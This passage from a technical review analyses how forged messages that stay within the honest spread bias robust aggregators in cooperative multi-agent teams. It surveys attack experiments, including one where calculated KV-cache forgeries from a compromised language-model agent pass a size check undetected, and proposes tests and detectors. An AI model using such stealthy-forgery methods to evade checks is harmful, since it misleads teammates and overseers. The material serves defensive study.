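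The forgers need no outliers for this. At ε = 0.2, their messages lie on average about 1.6σ from the honest mean, and many lie much closer. If the receiver uses the median and the team is large, forged messages anywhere above 0.32σ produce the entire shift.

In the reviewer's version of the budget from "A Little Is Enough", the attacker makes the forged value the median by solving Φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m). As the team grows with a fixed share ε of forgers, that fraction approaches 1/(2(1 − ε)). The budget therefore approaches the limit, measured in standard deviations, and an attacker who follows the formula in a large team does as much damage to the median as any attacker could.

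### When the limit does not apply

The derivation assumes that honest messages are independent and normal with a common mean, that the team is large enough for random variation to be negligible, and that each message has one coordinate. In a message with d coordinates, the median can shift by 0.32σ in each, for a total shift of 0.32σ√d, or about 2.5σ when d = 64.

The forgers must also be free to push in one direction, which an attacker has good reason to do. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2015) show that the bias vanishes for a broad family of rules if contamination is symmetric around the honest mean, but they call the practical limitations of that restriction serious and obvious.

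Loh states the limit for translation-invariant rules, where adding the same amount to every message adds that amount to the output. This excludes rules with a built-in preference for certain answers. For example, a server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack but useless, as Yin and colleagues note. A preference is reasonable, however, if the receiver knows something about the answer in advance.

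Such knowledge helps when it can distinguish between the two worlds, whose means are 0.64σ apart at ε = 0.2. Suppose σ is 1 m and the robots can meet only at posts 5 m apart. A receiver that rounds a median of 10.2 m to the nearest post gets 10 m, so the forgery has no effect. If the receiver knows only that the meeting point lies between 0 and 100 m, both worlds remain possible and the limit still applies.

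The receiver's own observations can also help, because it knows they aren't forged. If the meeting point doesn't move and the receiver's sensor errors are independent at each step, the average of ten readings has an error of σ/√10, or 0.32σ, which matches the bias limit. More readings reduce this error further, but they don't reduce the bias in the teammates' messages. Averaging would not remove a fixed calibration error, however.

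Judging the other readings by their distance from a single reading is not enough to exclude a forgery. *Fixing by Mixing* mentions a method for networks without a server in which each honest participant averages the vectors nearest to its own. In the running example, suppose the forger sends 11.2 and each honest robot averages its own value and the three nearest to it. The robots that measured 9.1 and 9.7 discard the forgery and get 10.0. Those that measured 10.2 and 11.0 discard the honest 9.1 and get about 10.5, a larger error than the median would have given.

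A receiver also has no readings of its own to average for things it cannot see, such as traffic beyond a car's view at the simulated junction.

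## What does a small shift cost the team?

One forger among five robots can move the median by about 0.30σ on average, or 30 centimetres when σ is 1 metre. The harm to the team depends on how strongly the receiver's action responds to the combined message and how much reward the team loses when that action is slightly wrong.

### From the combined message to the action

Some actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle. The receiver's sensitivity then has a ceiling, the Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest number L for which

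‖π(m) − π(m′)‖ ≤ L‖m − m′‖

holds for every pair of combined messages m and m′, where π(m) is the action the receiver takes after m. Suppose a robot drives toward the meeting point at 0.2 metres per second for every metre that remains. Then L is 0.2, and a shift of 0.30 m changes its speed by 0.06 m/s.

For a neural network, L covers the worst input and direction, so most shifts of the same size change the action less. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant to one input at a time of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, which earned a reward of 3,548 when undisturbed. Adding 0.4 to the tilt of its body left the reward at 3,584, while adding 0.4 to the speed at which its body rotates cut it to 415. With an offset of 0.1, no input reduced the reward by more than 8%. An offset of 0.4 may fall outside the normal spread of some inputs, so the test compares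 sensitivities and does not measure the effect of a message within the spread.

Training can lower L. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) found that networks with small Lipschitz bounds were significantly more robust to noise and targeted attacks, though a smaller bound can reduce performance.

Other agents score each action on a list and take the one with the highest score, so a shift doesn't affect their choice until it changes which action scores highest. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If each metre of shift changes any score by at most L, it reduces the margin by at most 2L, so the choice stays the same as long as the shift is less than margin/(2L) metres.

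Suppose the robots have docks at 8 m and 12 m and go to the one nearer the median of their estimates. Each dock's score is minus its distance from the median, so L is 1. With the fifth robot's real estimate of 9.5, the median is 9.7 and the scores are −1.7 and −2.3, so the choice stays the same if the median shifts by less than 0.3 m. The forged estimate of 11.2 raises the median by 0.5 m to 10.2, and the team goes to the dock at 12 m instead. If the second dock were at 13 m, the boundary would be at 10.5, and a single forger could not change the choice because it cannot raise this median above 10.2.

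The switch does no harm here because the true coordinate, 10.0, is equally far from both docks. If the scores are accurate, a switched choice lowers the team's score by at most 2L times the error in the combined message, so the choices that are easiest to overturn often do the least harm when wrong. A small shift does serious harm when the scores change steeply, for instance when a half-second difference turns a clear crossing into a collision.

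### How often a round fails

Now suppose the robots must reach a particular dock, and a round fails if the median is more than 1 m from the true coordinate. Each honest estimate is more than 1 m too high with probability p = 1 − Φ(1) = 0.159, and more than 1 m too low with the same probability.

With five honest senders, the median is too high when at least three of the five estimates are:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.031.

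The chance that it is too low is the same, so 6.2% of rounds fail.

Now one sender reports 1.5 m above the true coordinate. That value is already too high, so two of the four honest estimates are enough to complete a majority:

6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.121.

The median is too low only if at least three of the four honest estimates are too low, which has probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.014. In total, 13.5% of rounds fail because the median is either too low or too high.

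Any forged value more than 1 m too high has the same effect, so a forged 25.0 also causes 13.5% of rounds to fail. A forgery within 1 m of the true coordinate helps the team. Three of the four honest robots must then err in the same direction for a round to fail, which lowers the failure rate to 2.8%. An attacker limited to z = 0.5 would therefore do more harm by not changing the messages.

An attacker that reads the honest messages first can do more damage, because it can push in whichever direction two honest robots already err. The failure rate then rises to 24%.

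The plain mean does better against the small forgery. It fails in 2.5% of rounds when everyone is honest, in 4.1% with a forgery at +1.5 m, and in nearly all rounds with a forged value of 25.0.

The tolerance matters as much as the aggregator. The next table gives the failure rates for the median.

| Permitted error | Five honest senders | One sender at +1.5 m | One sender at +15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
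| 0.5 m | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| 1 m | 6.2% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 m | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.31% |

A designer can also start from an acceptable loss. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does this for agents that see only part of their surroundings. It computes the largest change in the observations that keeps the loss below a chosen threshold. If the robots may miss the dock in 1% of rounds, the tolerance must be 1.39 m with five honest senders and 1.74 m with one forger who sends values beyond the tolerance.

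If each round fails independently with probability q, the probability of at least one failure in T rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^T.

| Rounds | At least one failure, all honest | At least one failure, one sender at +1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 27% | 52% |
| 10 | 47% | 77% |
| 20 | 72% | 95% |

If fixed calibration errors cause most of the spread in honest messages, the rounds are not independent. The attack then tends to make a minority of teams miss in every round and the rest in none.

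### From failed rounds to lost return

A team's return is the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies, now known as the performance difference lemma. Let π be the team's behaviour with honest messages and π̃ its behaviour under attack. Then

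J(π̃) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)].

J is the expected return. The advantage A(s, a) is the difference in expected return, starting from situation s, between taking action a before behaving as the team does with honest messages and behaving that way from the start. A negative advantage means the action is worse than the honest team's average. E is an average over the situations and actions that occur under attack, with later ones counting for less. Chen and colleagues apply the same formula to an agent with corrupted observations, and a combined message is part of what a receiver observes.

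Suppose each successful round earns 1 point, each failed round earns 0, and γ is 0.99, so that a reward 69 rounds away counts half. The honest team earns 0.938 points per round on average. Success therefore has an advantage of 0.062 and failure one of −0.938. Under attack, the average advantage is

0.135 × (−0.938) + 0.865 × 0.062 = −0.073.

Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives a loss of 7.3 points, from 93.8 to 86.5.

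If a failed round ends the mission, the same attack cuts the team's expected return by more than half, from 13.1 points to 6.0. The loss in points is similar, but the team now forfeits 14.0 points with each failure, the amount the honest team would have earned from a successful round and everything after it.

| | A failure costs one round | A failure ends the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, all honest | 93.8 | 13.1 |
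| Expected return, one sender at +1.5 m | 86.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of return lost | 8% | 54% |

The formula is hard to apply to a real team because it averages over the situations the team gets into when attacked. Recordings of normal operation may contain few of these situations, and the honest team may never have learned to handle them.

### How loose the general bounds are

Bounds avoid this difficulty by assuming the worst. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study an attacker who changes what an agent observes but not the world itself. They prove that

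loss ≤ 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · D,

where R is the largest possible reward in one step, in absolute value. D is the total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent gives to any set of actions with true and with altered observations, in the worst situation.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. For the robots, success and failure can stand in for the actions, so D is 0.135 − 0.062 = 0.073. This gives a bound of 1,445 points, about 200 times the real loss of 7.3. No team can earn more than 100 points, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005.

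Most of the slack comes from allowing every wrong action to ruin the whole future. If C is the most that a single action can change the later return, a tighter bound follows from the lemma and an inequality that *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses for a single step:

loss ≤ C · D/(1 − γ).

When a failure loses only that round, C is 1 and the bound is 7.3, which equals the true loss. When a failure ends the mission, C is 14.0 and the bound is 102, far above the true loss of 7.1, because the bound still includes rounds after the mission is over.

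Another bound on the loss depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant L, which here measures how fast the action probabilities change with the observation, summed over all actions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss is at most 2Lε/(1 − γ)² if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and no observation moves by more than ε. The result applies to a cooperative team treated as a single agent with a joint action. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 × Lε. Since no team can lose more than 200 points, the bound is informative only if Lε is below 0.01. The value of ε must also cover the largest shift at any step, which can be well above the average of 0.30σ.

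When actions are continuous and a policy always picks one exact speed, any change of speed, however small, makes D equal to 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore add normally distributed noise to the action. If a forgery raises the robot's speed by 0.06 m/s and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, D is 2Φ(0.3) − 1, or 0.24. (Their approximation for small changes gives twice as much, apparently because it leaves out a factor of one half.) With D at 0.24, the bound is about 4,700 points.

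But small changes can cause heavy losses. In the same paper, a simulated walking humanoid earned 5,271 points undisturbed and 5,648 when random noise altered each normalised input by up to 0.075. The strongest attack of that size cut its reward to 884. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range took an agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. These attackers used the agent's own network to choose every change, and the only limit was how far the altered observation could be from the true one. A compromised teammate also has to get its change through an aggregator.

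### When all receivers err together, and when they disagree

If the robots only have to gather somewhere, a broadcast forgery does no harm, because all of them drive to the same wrong place.

The attacker can split the team by sending different forged values to different robots. If it sends 11.2 to two of the honest robots and 8.8 to the other two, the first pair computes a median of 10.2 and the second 9.7, so the pairs stop half a metre apart. The attacker can separate the two medians by at most the gap between the two middle honest values, which averages 0.59σ and exceeds 1 m in 19% of rounds.

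Splitting the robots does little harm in a search. Suppose the team is looking for a dropped tool, each robot sees 1 m around the point it computed, and only one robot needs to find it. A forgery broadcast to the whole team makes all the robots look in the same place and miss the tool, whereas different forgeries make them search two places, which is better than what the honest team does.

| Task (four honest receivers) | No attack | Same forgery to all, +1.5 m | +1.5 m to two robots, −1.5 m to two |
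|---|---|---|---|
| Gather within 1 m of one another | 0% fail | 0% fail | Up to 19% fail |
| Search, with one robot within 1 m of the tool | 6% fail | 13.5% fail | 3% fail |

Many tasks reward both accuracy and agreement. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analyses agents who want their actions to suit the circumstances and also to match others' actions. Suppose a robot's loss is (1 − r) times its squared error plus r times its squared distance from the team's average position. Each robot's loss is (1 − r)b² if they all err by b in the same direction, but b² if half err by b one way and half the other way. With r = 0.9, the loss from the split is ten times the loss from the common error.

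In computer science, equivocation means sending conflicting messages to different neighbours. According to *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019), exact agreement despite f compromised members requires at least 3f + 1 members if messages are sent separately to each member, but only 2f + 1 if every message reaches everyone. Five robots are enough for one forger in either case, but for two only if every message reaches everyone.

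Agreement does not remove a bias that the members share. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) requires honest members to end up close to one another and within the range of the honest starting values. For the robots, that range is 9.1 to 11.0 m. A protocol could settle on 11.0 m and meet both requirements, but a team that needs to be within 1 m of the dock would be at the limit of its tolerance.

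In distributed training without a server, researchers have tested attacks that send a different forgery to each neighbour. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) introduces one called "dissensus", which pushes participants apart. If everyone is connected to everyone else and takes plain averages, the pushes cancel and the participants still reach the correct consensus. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) combines the idea with the "A Little Is Enough" attack. The attacker adds a multiple of the honest standard deviation to each receiver's own vector and tunes the multiple for that receiver. If the attack is poorly tuned, rules that trim extreme values drop the forgeries and the attack has no effect.

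### What makes the damage large or small

The team's ability to recover from an error matters more than the size of the shift. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that when an agent copies an expert but cannot recover from mistakes, its losses can grow with the square of the number of steps. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, an agent that recovers at once loses an average of 0.1 steps out of 100, while one that never recovers loses about 5.

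Feedback can limit an error even while the attack continues. Suppose forged messages add 0.3 m to a robot's position error at every step. If the robot also removes a fifth of its accumulated error each time, for example by watching a landmark, the error levels off at 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 m. Without correction, it reaches 6 m after 20 steps. If the accumulated error grows by a tenth at every step, as it might in a vehicle that is losing its balance, it reaches 17 m in the same 20 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially even in tasks that seem harmless.

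The more the receiver relies on its teammates' messages, the more harm a small shift does. If it weights the combined message and its own reading equally, the shift in its estimate is halved. A robot whose own sensor has a standard deviation of 0.3 m could ignore the messages and still miss the dock in fewer than 1 in 1,000 rounds. The cars at the simulated junction don't have that option, so a small shift at the wrong moment could harm them far more than it harms robots that can drive back and try again.

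## What have experiments on communicating teams found?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested adversarial messages that stay within the honest spread, though one may exist, particularly in the newer research on vehicles that pool their sensor data. A direct test would start with a trained team whose members combine messages with a median, a trimmed mean or a distance filter. The researchers would measure the spread of honest messages, forge one sender's messages within it and record how much return the team loses.

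*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the concern that forged messages can bias the agents that use them even when the messages stay inside the range a trimmed mean accepts. The agents in that paper exchange network parameters while they are still learning, so the setting is closer to distributed training than to a team whose messages guide the next action.

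The two closest experiments each leave out a different part of the test. In one, vehicles combined their messages with a median, but the limit on forged messages was not based on the spread of honest ones. In the other, the attacker matched the size of its forgeries to honest agents' messages, but the receiver did not use a median.

### Vehicles and drones that share what they see

In the 2021 vehicle experiment, Tu and colleagues let one vehicle or drone in each scene send altered feature maps, in which no number differed from its true value by more than 0.1. The attacker used the receiver's own network to calculate which changes would hide real objects and create false ones. The detection score, from 0 to 100, rises when the receiver finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts only if the predicted box closely overlaps the real one.

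The vehicles used simulated laser scans based on recordings of real traffic. The table gives their score without an attack and then with one. The number of vehicles includes the attacker and the receiver.

| How the receiver combines the maps | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.1 → 0.9 | 89.3 → 12.9 | 92.4 → 41.8 |
| Learned network that uses a mean | 82.2 → 7.6 | 89.9 → 52.3 | 92.9 → 76.2 |
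| Learned network that uses a median | 82.1 → 12.8 | 87.1 → 67.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 |

The attack weakened as honest vehicles joined. With the median, the loss fell from 69 points with two vehicles to 19 with four and about 4 with six. The median did better under attack than the mean in every case, but one compromised vehicle among four still caused a 19-point loss.

Both the number and the share of honest vehicles mattered. When half of the vehicles were attackers who planned their changes together, the network with a mean scored 7.6 with two vehicles, 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six. Planning together helped the attackers. When two attackers among four vehicles each chose their changes alone, the network scored 39.0 instead of 28.3.

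The drones, which used plain averaging, were much more vulnerable. Two drones scored 66.3 without an attack and 0.4 under attack. With an attack, four drones scored 4.5 and six scored 13.8.

Much of the harm to the vehicles came from the attacker building on its earlier changes. Scans arrived ten times a second, which left time for only one round of calculation per scan, so the attacker started each round from the changes it had used on the previous scan. When it started from scratch each time, the score with two vehicles was 57.0 instead of 7.6.

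The median may look safer in this test than it is. A small change to a number affects the median only if that number is the middle one. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore can't tell which way to change the other numbers, even when a slightly larger change would make one of them the middle value. An attack designed for the median might do better.

### Why a limit of 0.1 is not a limit by honest spread

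Tu and colleagues call the altered messages indistinguishable from the originals, but a receiver compares messages with one another. How much a change of 0.1 stands out therefore depends on how much the honest maps differ from each other.

Suppose some vehicles can see a parked car clearly and others can't, so one number in their maps has a standard deviation of 0.5. A change of 0.1 is then only 0.2σ, and an attacker with a budget of z = 1 could move the number by up to 0.5. Over empty road, the honest maps might nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The same change of 0.1 is then 5σ, which a simple check would catch.

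The experiment could therefore understate the harm done by an attacker whose messages stay within the honest spread in some parts of the map, and overstate it in others. The score of 86.3 for six vehicles using a median is neither an upper nor a lower limit on that harm.

### Which messages and moments matter most

Ma and Li used the same kind of limit in their two-agent game, allowing each number to change by at most 0.3. They compared their attack with the method of Xue and colleagues but not with random noise, so we can't tell how far random changes of the same size would have lowered the win rate.

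Standen and colleagues tested larger teams of 3 to 20 agents to study when an attacker should strike and which messages it should change. The attacker altered the messages that one victim received, moving each by a straight-line distance of at most 1. The researchers chose that limit by trying several sizes, not by measuring how much honest messages differ. In the teams that suffered most, the agents shared their observations, and the receiver's network took each message as a separate input instead of combining the messages with an aggregator.

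The next table compares three attackers on the simulated road network with up to 20 cars to show the effect of timing. Each attacked at about half of the time steps and altered randomly chosen messages by the same method. They differed only in how they chose which car to attack and when. Each car has two actions, stop and go, and gives each one a score that estimates the reward that will follow.

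| When the attacker strikes | How often the victim's action changes | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | −28.2 | 0.14 |
| When the ratio of the best score to the worst is high | 100% | −29.4 | 0.16 |
| When the best score is high | 100% | −58.0 | 2.83 |
| When the gap between the best and worst scores is large | 96% | −188.7 | 15.23 |

The gap did much better than the ratio because it is the car's own estimate of how much its choice matters. A large gap therefore marks moments when a wrong action does a lot of harm.

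Standen and colleagues' own method chooses the victim, the moment and the messages by calculating how strongly each message affects the victim's scores. One version lowered the reward to −218.4. With the same method of choosing the victim and moment but random messages, the reward was −227.7, so the choice of messages made little difference here. Choosing the messages did help the attacker on a smaller road network with up to five cars, where the reward was −1.3 without an attack, −7.5 with random messages and −9.8 with chosen ones.

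A compromised teammate controls only its own messages, but it could send honest ones most of the time and forge only those that arrive just before a critical decision. A receiver would then have fewer forgeries to notice. The attacker would need to know roughly how its teammates score their actions, which it could perhaps estimate from the network of the agent it controls.

Teams that had learned to send symbols lost far less reward. On the larger road network, the worst attack on them lowered the reward from −25.8 to −32.8. This smaller loss is weak evidence of safety, because these attackers could not swap one valid symbol for another.

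In a navigation game, several attacks on about a quarter of the steps helped the agents, raising the reward from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents were less well trained than their method assumes. A small loss in such a test may therefore mean that the forged messages happened to correct the agents' own mistakes rather than that the team resists attack.

### Attacks on observations instead of messages

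Other researchers alter what the agents observe. An agent's own observation goes into its policy without passing through an aggregator, so these results don't show how well a median or a filter would protect a team. A test on messages could still use the controls and measures of stealth from these experiments.

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) asked how much harm an attacker can do without a copy of the agents' policies. In their Misalign attack, a network learns to predict each agent's observation from the observations of the others. The attacker makes small changes to the observations to make these predictions as wrong as possible. For example, two agents trying to intercept a target might see it in different places. In a second attack, Hadamard, the attacker reads nothing and shifts each agent's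 observation in a direction at right angles to the shifts applied to the others.

The experiments tested both attacks on 22 tasks in which agents collected food on a grid, moved shelves in a warehouse or fought battles in the video game StarCraft. In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack that used an imitation of the agents' policies. In two of the StarCraft battles, Misalign did almost as well as an attacker with full access to the policies.

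Andam and colleagues also measured how long the team took, which a count of successes may not reflect. In one food task on an 8 × 8 grid, changing each number in the messages by up to 0.2 made the game last 52% longer. Changes of up to 0.75 made it last almost four times as long as normal.

Misalign has nearly the opposite aim to an in-spread attack. It succeeds by making the agents' information disagree more than honest information would, whereas an in-spread forgery has to look ordinary beside the other messages. If an attacker used Misalign on messages, a receiver that compared senders might notice. Misalign also worked best when it targeted at least half of the agents, and no median can withstand an attack on that many.

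Random noise is an essential control, because in three of the study's six StarCraft battles, Hadamard did not clearly do more harm than the strongest random noise. The kind of noise also matters, because uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a typical size of 0.058 per number, while noise that adds either −0.1 or 0.1 at random has a size of 0.1. Andam and colleagues included both kinds. Tu and colleagues used uniform noise, so the noise that left their vehicles unharmed was probably smaller than the attack they compared it with.

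Andam and colleagues leave detection to future work, but *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures it. At each step, the paper's attack, AdapAM, chooses one agent and an action that would hurt the team. It then uses a network trained to imitate that agent to search for the smallest change to the agent's observation that will trigger the action. When AdapAM attacked at every step of a StarCraft battle with 27 agents, the agents' win rate fell from 94% to 28%.

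They measured stealth in two ways:

- **Size of the change.** The largest change to any number in the observation was between 0.10 and 0.19 across eight games, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for an attack that added random noise to every agent's observation.
- **Detection of odd actions.** An existing detector predicts what each agent will do and flags unlikely actions. Its F1 score was 0.36 to 0.71 against AdapAM and 0.82 to 0.92 against the random noise.

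The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. But the score also depends on how common attacks are. A detector that judges each of 27 agents separately and flags them all scores 1 if the attacker targets every agent, but 0.07 if the attacker targets only one. An attack on one agent can therefore look stealthier than an attack on all of them, even if the detector is equally useless against both.

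As in the vehicle experiment, the size of the change is the distance from the original observation. Neither measure shows whether a forged message would look unusual among teammates' messages.

### Language-model agents that pass internal states

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, came closer to a limit set by the other senders. They studied question-answering teams of language-model agents, in which several specialists each read part of the evidence and a coordinator gives the final answer. Each specialist sends the coordinator a short text, which a person can check, and its internal state, which a person can't. The internal state is the KV cache, the numbers the specialist's model has stored while reading.

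Passing internal states made the team more accurate. Its answers exactly matched the correct ones on 33.8% of 65 questions, compared with 23.1% when the specialists sent only text.

The researchers then let an attacker control one specialist in each question. In the strongest attack, the attacker used the coordinator's network to find a change to the specialist's state that made the correct answer less likely, while keeping the altered part about as large as the honest specialists'. Within the same series of runs, accuracy fell from 0.323 without an attack to 0.077 with it. A check that compared the size of each specialist's state with the sizes of its peers' states flagged none of the 65 forgeries.

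| State sent by the compromised specialist | Exact-match accuracy | Correct answers out of 65 | Forgeries flagged by the size check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.323 | 21 | – |
| Changed in a random direction, normal size | 0.354 | 23 | 0 |
| Taken from another question, normal size | 0.338 | 22 | 0 |
| Changed in a calculated direction, normal size | 0.077 | 5 | 0 |
| Eight times the normal size | 0.000 | 0 (before the check) | 65 |

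The most informative comparison in the experiment is between two forgeries of normal size, one in a random direction and one in a calculated direction. Both passed the check, but only the calculated one did harm. The crude forgery, which was eight times too large, did even more damage without the check, but accuracy recovered to 0.385 once the check removed it.

The team also did worse than its specialists did when they answered alone, each with only part of the evidence, and averaged an accuracy of 0.202. On a second set of 100 questions, accuracy also fell, from 0.470 to 0.160, and the check again flagged no forgeries.

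However, a state can have a normal size and still fall outside the honest spread. A robot that reports a meeting point 10 m west of its base instead of 10 m east sends a vector of the same length, although the two points are 20 m apart. Other statistics did detect some of the forged states, and the best simple one caught about 35% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest states.

The coordinator read all the states together instead of combining them with a median or another robust aggregator, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a rule would have limited the damage. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw evidence that the others didn't. In one test, 10 of the team's 21 correct answers depended on a particular specialist, and removing that specialist made the answer wrong. A rule that discards unusual states could therefore cause wrong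 answers even without an attacker.

The attacker was also unusually powerful. It had full access to the coordinator's network, knew the correct answer and calculated a new change for every question. When it reused a change calculated for a different question, accuracy fell to 0.246, but the drop could be due to chance. A single change applied to all questions did no harm. An ordinary compromised teammate would probably do much less damage than this attacker did.

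### How close each experiment comes

The table lists the experiments from the closest to a direct test to the most distant.

| Experiment | What the attacker alters | Limit on the forgery | How the receiver combines messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Messages | 0.1 per number from the original | Mean or median |
| Brito and Baquero | Messages (internal states) | Same size as peers' states | Reads all states together |
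| Standen and colleagues | Messages | Distance of 1 from the original | Takes each message as a separate input |
| Ma and Li | Messages | 0.3 per number from the original | Receives only one message |
| Chen and colleagues (AdapAM) | Observations | As close to the original as possible | Not tested |
| Andam and colleagues | Observations | A fixed amount per number from the original | Not tested |

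### What a direct test would compare

The simulated junction would be a good place to start, because the cars depend heavily on messages and collisions are easy to count. The researchers would train a separate team for each aggregator, because a team trained with the mean and then switched to the median might perform worse for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Researchers would then run each team without an attacker and record its messages. They would calculate the standard deviation σ of each message coordinate across senders at each time step, and how far whole messages usually lie from the honest mean. They would need to do this separately for agents with different roles or views.

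The attack itself would use several values of z, from 0 up to about 3. The other conditions show what causes any loss.

| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| All senders honest | The team's normal return and the rate of false alarms |
| No communication | How much the team gains from messages |
| Forgery at z = 0 (the honest mean) | The effect of losing one sender's own information |
| Forgeries at increasing z | How the loss grows with the size of the push |
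| Random noise of the same size | Whether the direction of the push matters |
| Unrestricted outlier | Whether the aggregator limits crude forgeries |

A forgery at z = 0 differs from an honest message. It would help the five robots reach their dock, but in a team where each agent sees something different, it would remove information the others need. Without a z = 0 condition, researchers could mistake either effect for the effect of the push.

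The noise should have the same total size as the forgery, which the researchers could achieve by adding zσ or −zσ to the honest mean at random in each coordinate. They would also need to test two versions of the attack, one that pushes every coordinate the same way and one that uses the receiver's network to choose the direction. The results for vehicles and language-model agents suggest that the two versions could have very different effects.

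When the robots had to come within 1 m of the dock, an attacker who sent a small forgery instead of a huge one caused far fewer failures with the plain mean but just as many with the median.

Comparing an attacked team with one that doesn't communicate shows how large the loss is. In Brito and Baquero's experiment, communication raised accuracy from 0.202 to 0.323, a gain of 0.121. The attack lowered it by 0.246, about twice that gain. For cars that avoid most collisions only because they communicate, the same comparison would show how much of that benefit survives an attack.

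Each result also needs a detection rate. The researchers could set the detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of honest messages, then measure the share of forgeries it catches at each z. If a message has 64 independent coordinates with a known mean and σ, a check on total distance at this threshold would miss a forgery that puts every coordinate zσ from its mean until z reaches about 1.2. Losses at higher z would provide little evidence about in-spread messages, because the receiver could have rejected those forgeries.

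False alarms should be measured per mission as well as per message. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, and its mistakes are independent, an honest sender has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 messages. A team that expelled members after one alarm would soon lose most of its honest agents.

The test also needs enough rounds to distinguish the robots' failure rate under attack (13.5%) from their normal rate (6.2%). To do this with reasonable reliability, the researchers would need about 260 independent rounds in each condition. With 50 rounds in each, they would expect about seven failures under attack and three without, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

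## Can a receiver detect these messages or limit their effect?

A receiver that examines only one round of messages has little chance of finding a forged message that stays within the honest spread. Suppose one of five robots sends a value 1.5σ above the true coordinate. Even if the receiver knew that coordinate and discarded the message farthest from it, it would remove the forged message in only 56% of rounds. In the other 44%, at least one of the four honest messages would be farther away, so the receiver would discard an honest message and keep the forged one. A receiver can do better by comparing several senders, looking for patterns across the numbers in a message, or watching one sender over time.

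### Copies and shared patterns

The forgers in "A Little Is Enough" all send the same vector. Honest messages with independent noise in 64 numbers almost never match, so a receiver can reject exact duplicates. The attacker can disguise the copies by adding noise to each one, but must then use a smaller shift to keep each forgery as close to the mean as an honest message. An honest message lies about 8σ from the mean, and two honest messages lie about 11.3σ apart. If each forgery combines a shared shift of 0.6σ per coordinate with random noise of 0.8σ, it also lies about 8σ from the mean, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. But two such forgeries are only about 9σ apart, closer than roughly 99% of honest pairs. Comparing messages with each other cannot expose a lone compromised sender, because there is no second forgery to compare.

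A single forgery can still stand out if its shift follows a simple pattern. Suppose a forger raises all 64 numbers in a message by 0.5σ and adds enough noise to put the message the usual 8σ from the mean. The sum of the message's numbers is about 32σ too high. If the numbers in an honest message vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of 8σ, so the forged sum is about four standard deviations above the mean. Only about one honest message in 30,000 has a sum that high.

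The attacker can avoid that check by raising some numbers and lowering others. The receiver doesn't know which ones, but it can use a spectral test to find the direction in which messages vary most. The test subtracts each round's average, calculates how every pair of numbers varies together (the covariance matrix), and finds the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along that direction.

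With one such forger among five senders, the variance along the forger's pattern is about 4σ², compared with σ² when everyone is honest. One round is too little to reveal this, because the sample covariance of five honest messages with 64 numbers each has a largest eigenvalue of about 22σ² by chance. That figure falls to about 3.1σ² after 25 rounds and 1.6σ² after 200, so the pattern becomes detectable if the attacker keeps using it. But honest agents can also differ in a consistent pattern, so a scout that always watches the north side of a field could be mistaken for a forger.

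### How long a steady bias takes to detect

Suppose the attacker adds a fixed bias b to its robot's real reading in every round. The receiver knows the honest mean, and errors are independent from round to round. The receiver averages the sender's deviations from that mean over T rounds.

For an honest sender, this average has a standard deviation of σ/√T and exceeds 3.09σ/√T in 0.1% of cases. The receiver raises an alarm above that value. The compromised sender's average has the same standard deviation but centres on b, so it exceeds b − 1.645σ/√T in 95% of cases. The test reaches 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of catching the sender, when

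b − 1.645σ/√T = 3.09σ/√T, or T = (4.735σ/b)².

The next table gives the number of rounds this takes and how far the median of five messages shifts in the meantime. The shifts are smaller than those for a forged value placed exactly at zσ, because this attacker's messages keep the noise of honest messages.

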